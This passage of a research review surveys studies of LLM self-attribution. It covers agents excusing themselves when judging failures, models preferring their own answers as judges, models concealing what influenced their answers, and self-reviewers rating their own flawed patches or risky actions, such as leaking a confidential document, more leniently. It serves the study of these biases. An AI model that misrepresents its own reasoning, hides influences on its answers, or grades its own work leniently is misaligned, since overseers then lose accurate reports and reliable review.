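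GPT-5.1 then wrote example diagnoses in three stages. It began with the reaction that suits the role, so an executor complains about missing information and a reviewer accuses the executor of incompetence. It then checked this reaction against the evidence and gave a verdict, which had to be the same for both roles. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on these examples and then with reinforcement learning. The rewards were for following the format, naming the right cause and reaching the right answer, weighted 1:2:4. They call the trained model ReTAS.

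| Test | Model | Names the right cause | Excuses the agent only as actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | Qwen3-4B, both roles | 50.0% | 22.7% |
| Financial questions | with the three stages as a prompt | 57.6% | 14.1% |
| Financial questions | ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% |
| Database queries | Qwen3-4B, both roles | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Database queries | with the three stages as a prompt | 45.8% | 15.6% |
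| Database queries | ReTAS | 61.4% | 10.2% |

The reward for naming the right cause seems to matter, since without it the share of financial questions on which the model excused the agent only as actor rose from 5.4% to 16.8%. Some of the improvement carried over to the original ambiguous scenarios. After training on financial questions alone, the model excused the agent only as actor in 11 of the 100 scenarios with a planning agent, compared with 29 for plain Qwen3-4B.

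The two-role prompts in this test told the model to act as a defensive executor or a critical observer, so part of the 22.7% reflects instruction-following. On database queries, ReTAS still changed its verdict with its role 21.9% of the time, counting changes in every direction. The original answer was correct in 672 of the 1,034 database cases, so if the accuracy figure covers all of them, a judge that always reported no fault would score 65% and beat ReTAS. There is stronger evidence that training reduces bias towards the actor than that it makes a model good at diagnosing failures. The method also needs training cases with known causes, which are scarce in the disputes where a fair judge would be most useful.

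### Credit as well as blame

An earlier test did include successes. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases known from human psychology. To test for self-serving attribution, they told each model that it had failed or succeeded at a management task and asked how far internal factors explained its performance. GPT-4o scored 0.59 on a scale where 0 means no bias, roughly the score that ratings of 7 after success and 3 after failure would give. But the model had not performed the task, so its answers may only reflect an expectation of success, which Miller and Ross offered as one explanation for self-serving attribution in people.

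Other tests ask models to explain what happened to people in events the models had no part in. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tests, for example, whether models attribute a man's win in a mathematics competition to talent and a woman's to luck. This comparison concerns fairness between groups of people.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had pairs of LLM agents play a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Each player privately picks one of nine locations, and location L is worth L² points, so the furthest is worth 81. Locations further out also carry a higher risk of a predator attack, which makes players lose points. The pair ends up at the midpoint of the two choices and shares the outcome. After each of 60 rounds, each player rates their own share of the credit for a win or the blame for a loss, from 0 (all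 the partner's) to 1 (all their own), and the partner never sees the rating.

On average, people claimed 0.081 more credit than blame. The 800 agents, all copies of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, claimed 0.031 more. Much of the difference is because the agents chose an even split in 74% of rounds and rarely strayed far from it. Relative to how much individuals varied, the two biases were almost equally large, at 0.48 standard deviations for people and 0.43 for agents.

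| Player | Share of credit claimed after a win | Share of blame accepted after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Person, more cautious than partner | 0.469 | 0.300 |
| Person, bolder than partner | 0.656 | 0.619 |
| Agent, more cautious than partner | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Agent, bolder than partner | 0.656 | 0.568 |

Two partners' shares of the same outcome should add up to 1, which gives a rough check that most attribution experiments lack. The human averages add up to about 1.13 for credit and 0.92 for blame, so people claimed too much credit and accepted too little blame. The agents' averages add up to about 1.09 for credit and 1.00 for blame, so they also claimed too much credit, but between them they accepted all the blame.

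Both people and agents held the bolder partner more responsible, but after a loss this tendency was stronger in people and weaker in agents than after a win. For each step by which a person's choice was bolder than the partner's, the person's own share of responsibility rose by 0.042 after a win and 0.066 after a loss. For agents, it rose by 0.049 after a win and 0.036 after a loss. After a loss, cautious people used their partner's boldness to decline blame, while bold agents received relatively little extra blame. The human pattern has some justification, since a bolder choice makes an attack more likely.

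The sample of 800 copies gives a precise estimate for Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, but no evidence about other language models. The copies also varied only about half as much as humans in their appetite for risk, so the researchers gave each one a persona. The bold persona, for example, regards risk-taking as worthwhile and leans towards the bolder option. This text was still in the prompt when the agent assigned blame, so a bold agent that accepted little blame for a loss may just have been following its persona.

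### Does a model know why it erred?

In the studies so far, models chose between answers that the researchers supplied. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) let six models explain real mistakes in their own words. The models read three people's handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and tried to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The teenager's answer was the most formal, and several models confidently attributed it to an adult. Lee then revealed the ages and asked the models what had led to their original choices.

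Explanations that blamed the text or the circumstances appeared in only 4 of 603 sessions. The true rate when the model was wrong is probably somewhat higher, because the 603 include sessions in which it was right, and Lee searched for set phrases instead of having people read the explanations. The question also prompts a model to talk about its own reasoning. Even so, the rate is far too low to suggest a habit of making excuses.

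A model can accept blame without understanding its mistake. DeepSeek V4 blamed its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six models when it saw the answers without any background. An outsider who knew the right ages could have written the same explanation, because guessing that formal prose made a teenager sound older takes no inside knowledge.

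Privileged access is philosophers' term for knowledge of one's own mind that others can only infer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person feels but others must guess from outward signs. A model would show privileged access if it could report something about itself that another observer, given the same evidence of its behaviour, could not. One model seemed to do this when it correctly reported its own temperature setting after writing a sentence, but its answer followed the style of the sentence, which anyone could read. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predict their own temperature no better than that of other models.

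Other results are more favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to describe their internal workings explained their own computations better than more capable models could. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that this advantage isn't introspection, because a model already works in its own internal code, whereas another model has to learn to translate it. That is a fair point about psychology, but an investigator who wants to know what went wrong can still use the advantage.

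Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanations help other people's models predict what it will do next. A model first answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

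gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of the 30 points still available, or 30%. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model contributes some knowledge of itself when it explains its own answer.

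However, between about 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The explanation sounded principled but left out the sexes of the people, which had changed the decision. GPT-5.2 had not failed at a task and had no obvious stake in the outcome, so a model can explain itself misleadingly even when it has no obvious reason to protect itself.

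### Reporting what influenced an answer

Many errors begin with something the model read, such as a user's mistaken suggestion or a faulty search result. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report such influences correctly, an ability they call "self-attribution". They asked a model a question along with a suggested answer, and had it end its response with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depended on. Then they asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had first given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model had first given a different answer, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three repeats. They left out the remaining cases.

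Nine of the eleven frontier models reported an influential suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% of cases and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also named the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. GPT-5.5 had the best balance, naming the suggestion in 55% of the cases where it was influential and 23% of those where it was not. Averaged over the two kinds of cases, the eleven models scored between 50% and 66%, where guessing would score 50%.

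Wrong suggestions influenced these models' answers to only 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about common misconceptions, depending on the model. But when a suggestion leads a model to a wrong answer, the user will seldom learn this from the model.

Self-interest is a poor explanation for the model's silence about the user's suggestion. When a wrong suggestion caused an error, the model usually didn't mention it, even though it was a true and convenient excuse. When the suggestion was right, the model also left it out and so got credit for what the user knew. A tendency to present every answer as its own would explain both results.

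Nor is the failure a general inability. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only 8% of influential suggestions from users, but when the influence was an answer key in its system prompt, it reported 92%. (GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never reported the key, though it influenced them only 8 and 14 times.)

Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models on corrected versions of the models' own reports. They collected each model's answers, measured what had influenced those answers by removing the information, and rewrote the final line of each answer to match. On the main test of user suggestions, scores rose from 49–80% to 85–90%. All four trained models also scored higher than any of the eleven frontier models on the larger set of questions.

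Part of that score is easy to get. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it would score between 76% and 89%, because a model rarely gives a particular wrong answer unless someone suggests it. On a harder test that uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, Qwen3-8B improved from chance (49%) to 77%, so it had learned something that the user could not already see.

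The results depended on which part of the response the researchers trained. When they trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 74%, but the final answer stayed at 50%. An investigator who could read the reasoning would have had a moderately good account of the influence, but a user who saw only the final answer would have had none.

The effect of training also depended on the kind of information. Training on user suggestions alone made Qwen3-8B worse at reporting the influence of a search tool, and its score fell from 72% to 53%. Training on four kinds of information helped with some new kinds, but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt. Even the fully trained model was wrong in about 16% of cases. In 32 of the 50 unreported influences that the researchers examined, the model had presented the answer as its own knowledge. The researchers do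 not claim that the training taught introspection. A model could improve by learning which kinds of question it tends to be unsure about, and another model might learn that just as well.

### A useful witness and an unfit judge

If a model has inside knowledge of a failure, that is a reason to ask it what happened. When the transcript is unclear, an agent may be able to identify which instruction it relied on or which file it could not find. A witness with a stake in the outcome can still be useful, because somebody else can compare the account with other evidence and discount it, but nobody makes that check when the agent is also the judge.

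Inside knowledge does not correct a judge's bias. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, verdicts shifted with the judge's role even though the transcript was the same in both roles. A biased judge who knows more than anyone else can be harder to correct, because others can't check a ruling that rests on private knowledge. The agent's account is most useful when it leads to a claim that someone can test, for example that a particular file was missing.

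Suppose that 60 of 100 failures are an agent's fault and 40 have an outside cause. The agent blames an outside cause in 36 of the 40, but also in 24 of the 60. If the agent were the judge, it would be right 72 times. Suppose instead that a separate judge accepts the agent's 40 admissions and investigates its 60 excuses, using a method that is right 90% of the time. This judge is right 90 times, 36 on the admissions and 54 on the excuses. Investigating all 100 failures without consulting the agent would also give 90 right answers, but it would take 40 more investigations.

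The separate judge has to investigate, because if it simply believed the agent, it would be right no more often than the agent itself. The models that judged computer-using agents in *OSReward* made most of their errors in much this way. The judge can skip investigating admissions only if they are reliable, and here 36 of the 40 are true. If an agent blamed itself almost every time, as GPT-5.1 did when its partner was a human user, the judge would have to investigate the admissions too.

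## How often model judges prefer their own answers, and how this is measured

When a model judges competing explanations of its own failure, it may have written one of them. Many researchers suspect that model judges favour their own writing, which would give that explanation an advantage whoever it blames. Self-preference is the degree to which a judge favours its own output over another's output of equal quality. Estimates range from nothing to very large, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers account for differences in quality.

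### The first measurements

The simplest measure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks a particular model's answer. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates models gave themselves with the ones people gave them. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some of the other models. The researchers said they had too little data to determine whether the bias existed, and that a controlled test would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

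Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person, without being told who had written which. It was asked to choose the better summary in one test and its own summary in another. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

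The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. To check for other explanations, they also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, and these models' scores followed the same correlation. They count this as support for their hypothesis, but it also suggests that something other than recognition, such as decisiveness, could affect both scores. Both scores come from the model's confidence in choosing between two summaries, and training for recognition made the models more confident. Llama 2 had little basis for confidence before this training, since it reversed 89% of its preferences when the two summaries swapped places.

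A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggests that a model could favor its own answers without recognizing them. To check an answer, a judge more or less has to work out its own, and two attempts by the same model are likely to agree. Jin and colleagues found this kind of shared blind spot in models that answered questions about medical images.

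In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) used human votes to control for answer quality. They measured how often a judge agreed with people who preferred its own answer, minus how often it agreed with people who preferred the other answer. For GPT-4, these rates were 94.5% and 42.5%. The difference, 0.520, was the largest among the eight models tested. Three of the eight slightly undervalued their own answers.

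Even a perfect judge can score badly on this measure if its answers are usually better and people sometimes vote for the wrong one. Suppose a model's answer is better in 90 of 100 comparisons, and people choose wrongly 10% of the time. They will vote for the model's answer 82 times (81 rightly and 1 wrongly) and for the other answer 18 times (9 rightly and 9 wrongly). A perfect judge will agree with 81 of the 82 votes for its own answer but only 9 of the 18 votes against it, so its measured bias will be 0.49. GPT-4 was in a similar position, because people preferred its answers in 88% of the comparisons.

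Wataoka and colleagues also proposed that judges favour text they find familiar, which they measured by perplexity. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probabilities.

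Most of the open models in the study preferred low-perplexity answers, and four of the six did so more strongly than people. In most of them, the preference was about equally strong whether or not the judge had written the answer. On this account, a judge prefers its own text because it is familiar, and would favor equally familiar text by someone else just as much. But Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test this explanation on the model with the largest bias.

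### When the judge's answer really is better

A model that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own. To check whether such preferences were justified, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The models that answered more accurately preferred their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82, but they also judged more accurately. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics answer and exactly one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one 96.6% of the time.

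When the model's own answer was the wrong one, it still picked that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose that, in 100 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the model's answer is right in 96 and wrong in 4. If it picks its own answer in 91 of the 96 and in 86% of the 4, about 96% of its votes for itself are justified. An inquiry into the model's failures would look only at cases like the 4, so the share of justified votes has almost no bearing on it. Stronger models also tended to be worse in these cases, at least in mathematics and factual knowledge.

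Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the verdict of a panel of three other models as the reference. It measured self-preference by subtracting the panel's win rate for a judge's answers from the win rate the judge gave them. Comparing its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, and the panel gave them 54.5%. Qwen's figure was 2.2 points below the panel's, so by this measure it did not favour itself. A panel of models is an imperfect reference, since its members may share preferences that people do not. In a check of 100 comparisons, the panel agreed with human annotators on 74.

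By this measure, the smallest models were the most biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its own answers by 41.7 percentage points, and the much larger Qwen2.5-14B by only 2.1. This is consistent with the finding that stronger models are more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers are wrong, because the panel measure averages over all comparisons and strong models are wrong less often. But the small model's score may not reflect a preference at all. A judge that chooses at random will pick its own answers half the time, so if those answers should win only 8% of the time, it will appear to overrate them by 42 points.

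### Favouritism or guesswork

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a way to tell a biased judge from one that is guessing. They start by splitting bias into two parts. Accuracy here is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win. Unearned credit is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer deserves to lose, and recognised merit is the same probability when it deserves to win. Then

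bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × (1 − recognised merit)

If accuracy is 0.6, unearned credit 0.5 and recognised merit 0.8, the bias is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.08. In 100 comparisons, the judge votes for itself in 48 of the 60 it deserves to win and 20 of the 40 it deserves to lose. It gets 68 votes, 8 more than it deserves. The judge makes 32 mistakes, but the 12 against itself cancel out 12 of the 20 in its favour. If recognised merit fell to 0.5, the judge would make 50 mistakes, but the bias would be −0.10, so it would appear biased against its own answers.

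Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on unearned credit. Even that could be guesswork, because the questions a model answers badly are often ones that it also finds hard to judge. Their control takes each question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference answer, and replaces the judge's answer with one by another model that also lost. The judge sees the same question and the same winning answer, but nothing of its own. Self-preference is then only the difference:

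excess = probability of voting for its own losing answer − probability of voting for another model's losing answer

If the judge in the example gave other models' losing answers a probability of 0.45, only 0.05 of the undeserved 0.5 it gave its own losing answers could be attributed to authorship.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applied this control to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, it attributes 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. The detailed results show that the 89.6% is an average reduction across 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries, although the conference abstract describes it as the share covered by the findings that stayed significant.

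The average conceals large differences between judges:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-ended instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
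| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B seems to have chosen between answers at random. Several larger models still showed a significant excess of self-preference, though some of these estimates rest on little data. For example, Qwen2.5-72B made only 20 relevant errors in mathematics.

The results for news summaries cast doubt on the original finding by Panickssery and colleagues, since GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own losing summaries than for those of other models. This reversal may be partly an artefact, because the substitute summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have lost to the reference by a smaller margin than GPT-4's did. Roytburg and colleagues also tried stricter matching, using only substitutes with the same wrong answer or from models of similar overall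 ability. The results were consistent with the main ones but noisier.

A judge that guesses is no more useful to someone relying on its verdict than one that favours its own answers, because it picks the wrong answer just as often. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because hiding who wrote an answer will not help a judge that guesses.

### Current models and their peers

The models in those experiments are now old. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank its own model gave it from the average rank the seven other models gave it. On average, a model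 placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the others did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models favoured their own answers, including models with some of the weakest answers.

The measured gap slightly overstates each judge's bias because the other judges favor their own answers too. If every judge moves its own answer up by x places, it pushes each of the other seven down by x/7 on average. The measured gap is then x + x/7, so a gap of 1.22 means each judge raised its own answer by about 1.07 places.

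Judges can also disagree for good reasons, which is a more serious difficulty. Comparing judges on the same answer removes differences in quality between answers, but it doesn't show which judge is right. A model that ranks complete answers highly will probably also write them. Whether this is a bias or a defensible opinion about medicine depends on whether the extra detail helps doctors, and the other seven models' disagreement can't establish that. The effect was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models judged consultations with a simulated patient.

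*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for agents, measures how much model judges favor their own work. It takes the gap between a judge's score for its own work and its average score for other models' work, then subtracts the same gap as scored by other judges. The result was 0.11 points for Grok 4.5 and 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The latter is about twice the difference between the top two models on the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the strictest judge on the panel, so anyone who checked only its average severity might have thought it a safe choice.

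A judge may also favour writing by models in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models each wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, and each chose between model and human descriptions of the same items. The models chose model-written product descriptions far more often than people did. They chose GPT-4's between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the judge, while people chose them 36% of the time.

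But the models showed no detectable extra preference for their own descriptions. The estimate was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6, and the experiment would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more. The model that wrote a set of descriptions was also the judge that liked them most in only 4 of 15 cases. These were older models, and the descriptions all drew on the same facts, which left less room for differences of opinion than medical advice could. If a shared taste for model prose extends to explanations of failure, an agent's explanation would have an advantage over its user's even when a rival company's model is the judge.

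### Models from the same family

Developers often release several related models under one name, and a developer may well use one of them to judge another. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied this practice with four families of open models. Judges compared pairs of answers from different families, including their own, but never judged answers they had written themselves.

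The obvious estimate compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Qwen's judge preferred Qwen answers in 62% of comparisons and gave the other families an average of 46%, a difference of 16 points. But the other judges also liked Qwen's answers, which were the best of the four. The corrected estimate keeps the family of the answer fixed and compares the judges:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Obvious estimate (points) | Corrected estimate (points) |
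|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

The Yi and Qwen judges favour their own model families equally, although the obvious estimate suggests that Yi's judge is fair and Qwen's is badly biased. Yi's answers were the weakest, which hid its judge's bias.

Familiarity explains part of this. Answers from the judge's own family had an average perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference, the statistical effect of family fell by 61%. They rightly don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, since related models also share other things that correlate with low perplexity, such as training data. The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the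 order of the two answers was swapped, so position often mattered more than family.

Results from other studies are more mixed. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own family than other judges were. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to risks to children, found signs of family bias across 7,489 verdicts, but not enough to change how the models ranked. Judges therefore cannot be relied on to be neutral towards their own families, but their bias is usually small enough to matter only when models score similarly.

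### Accepting a valid correction

Accepting a correction means admitting that something was wrong, so it is closer to accepting blame than choosing between two answers is. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own work. Four mid-sized models wrote drafts under simple instructions, such as to use only capital letters or to include a certain word. A program found drafts that broke an instruction and confirmed that a small edit would fix the fault without breaking any other instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation.

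Across 85 drafts, the models rejected 15.3% of valid corrections to their own work, while the outsiders rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign that the models favored their own drafts. The judging was on-policy, since each model made its decision in the same conversation where it had written the draft.

The comparison is imperfect because each outsider came from a different family and some were much stricter than others. The models rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of corrections to their own drafts, while the outsiders' rates ranged from 8.8% for GPT-4o mini's drafts to 43.6% for Llama's. An outsider that rejects many corrections could mask a model's bias toward its own draft. Guey and Bougault therefore describe the effect as weak or absent, but cannot exclude one smaller than about 13 percentage points.

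When a model rejected a correction to its own draft, it nearly always gave a specific objection. Another model sorted the 39 stated reasons and classified only one as a preference for the original. One edit added a required name to a limerick but, according to the model that had written the limerick, spoiled the rhyme scheme. That objection may have been correct, because the program checked only whether the draft followed the formal instructions. Stated reasons are weak evidence of why a model rejected a correction, though, and a defensive judge would probably also give specific objections.

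These faults were small, and a model can recognize a missing word as soon as someone points it out. Whether an agent misunderstood a vague request is much more debatable.

### From answers to explanations of failure

In most of these experiments, judges decide which answer is better, whereas an investigator wants to know which explanation of a failure is true. Judges did score explanations in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), where agents described what circuits (groups of connected components inside a model) do. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 each gave agents running on their own model slightly higher marks for task accuracy than the other judge did. For description quality, however, Gemini gave GPT's agent 0.58, while GPT gave it 0.48. There was no consistent favouritism, but the explanations were about how circuits work, not about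 the judges' own failures.

These methods also work fairly well for explanations of failure. A researcher can hold an explanation fixed and compare the judge's verdict with those of others, or replace the judge's false explanation with another model's equally false one. Either test works best with a planted fault, so that the true cause is known. The effect of familiarity probably carries over too, because an explanation in the judge's own words will have low perplexity for it whatever the subject. The problem of guesswork may also carry over, because a model that has just failed a task may not understand the task well enough to say why.

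The percentages do not carry over to explanations, and even the direction of the bias may change. When a judge compares answers, preferring its own also makes it look good, but an explanation it wrote can make it look bad. The models in Lee's experiment almost always blamed themselves for their mistakes, so a judge that prefers its own writing might favour an explanation that blames the judge. Li and colleagues, however, found that models blamed an agent less when they were playing that agent, but the models chose between causes they had not written.

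An experiment could separate a judge's preference for its own writing from its preference for being excused. The judge would assess four explanations of the same failure, two written by itself and two by another model, with one in each pair blaming the judge and the other blaming something else. Suppose the judge accepts its own explanations 70% of the time when they excuse it and 60% when they blame it, and accepts the other model's 60% and 50% of the time. Authorship then raises acceptance by 10 percentage points, and so does excusing the judge. Half the failures would need to be the judge's fault, because otherwise a judge that simply recognised the true cause would seem biased towards excusing or blaming itself.

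## What changes when the judge can tell that the work is its own

A judge's own answer differs from another model's in content as well as authorship, so some researchers show a judge the same item several times and change only the signs of who made it. Because the item's quality and style stay the same, a change in the verdict cannot be due to either.

### One patch, three conversations

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked with a role. The user's turns contain requests, and the assistant's turns contain the model's replies. The model's only record of writing those replies is the text itself, so anyone who controls the conversation can make work look like the model's own by placing it in an assistant turn.

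Khullar and colleagues asked models for the same rating in three ways. In the same-turn format, the model writes a patch and rates it in one reply, as the user requested. In the later-turn format, the patch appears in the conversation as the model's previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the fresh-context format, the user starts a new conversation by presenting the patch and asking for a rating, without naming an author. Self-attribution bias is how much higher a model rates the same work in either of the first two formats than in the third.

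The researchers tested models from the Claude, Gemini, Gemma, GPT and GPT-OSS families. They count ten models but list eleven. The models rated the correctness of patches for SWE-bench problems, the security risk of patches, and the risk of actions on a computer, such as following a link or forwarding a company email. Every model showed the bias in at least one setting, but not all of them showed it in every setting.

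For code correctness, where the benchmark's tests show which patches pass, the measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This curve plots the share of good patches that a judge accepts against the share of bad ones, as its threshold for acceptance moves. The area has a simpler meaning:

AUROC = P(a random passing patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one) + ½ P(they get equal ratings)

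A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, the area was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 in the later-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Counting a tie as half a mistake, GPT-5 ranked a failing patch above a passing one in about 1 pair in 100 in the fresh context, and in about 11 pairs in 100 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. (A score of 0.99 is remarkably high for a judge that only reads a patch, so harder tests would probably give lower figures in all three formats.)

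The judge became worse at telling passing patches from failing ones as well as more lenient, since adding the same amount to every rating would have left the area unchanged. GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches, the ones a reviewer most needs to stop, more than its ratings of passing patches, and this moved the two groups closer together. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, because a patch already rated 9 out of 10 can hardly gain more.

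The effect on risk ratings was sometimes much larger. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch with a security flaw when it appeared to be their own. In a simulation with company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had just disclosed the document itself. Such extreme reversals were rare, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. In the computer-use tests, Khullar and colleagues left out cases in which a model denied having taken the action or substituted a safer one, so the results cover only cases in which the model went along with the premise.

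When the researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security of its code, the bias showed no consistent trend.

### Why fixed examples can mislead

In an off-policy test, Khullar and colleagues placed one model's patch in another model's assistant turn, and the gap between formats mostly disappeared. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the area was 0.99 in both the same-turn and the later-turn format. If the gap arose because the fresh-context prompt sounds harsher, for example because it calls the patch a proposal, it should have remained when a different model wrote the patch. The researchers also had each model rate patches from every other model, and the inflated ratings were concentrated where models rated their own patches. This suggests that the result isn't just due to Sonnet being a better judge than GPT-5.

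A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of patches may therefore expect too much of it. Suppose that the ratings of passing and failing patches follow normal curves of equal width. On the fixed set, where the area is 0.99, the developer chooses a threshold that stops 95% of failing patches and 5% of passing ones. The model then starts reviewing its own work, and the ratings of failing patches rise until the area is 0.89, while the ratings of passing patches do not change. With the same threshold, the reviewer now stops only about 54% of failing patches, a drop the developer could not see in the original test results.

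Off-policy tests can even suggest a bias in the wrong direction. In one test, models rated the harmfulness of fixed essays, with and without signs that the essays were their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient on essays that appeared to be its own, by 0.74 points out of 10, but seven of the ten models ranked in this test were harsher, Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points. A developer might conclude from this that most models judge their own work more harshly. But fixed examples don't always hide the bias. In 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, models often gave lower risk ratings to actions that appeared to be their own, although they had not chosen any of them.

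All these conversations were short. A working agent may review its code after hundreds of steps, or after software has condensed the early part of the conversation into a summary. Khullar and colleagues did not test whether the bias grows or fades under those conditions.

### Telling the judge whose work it is

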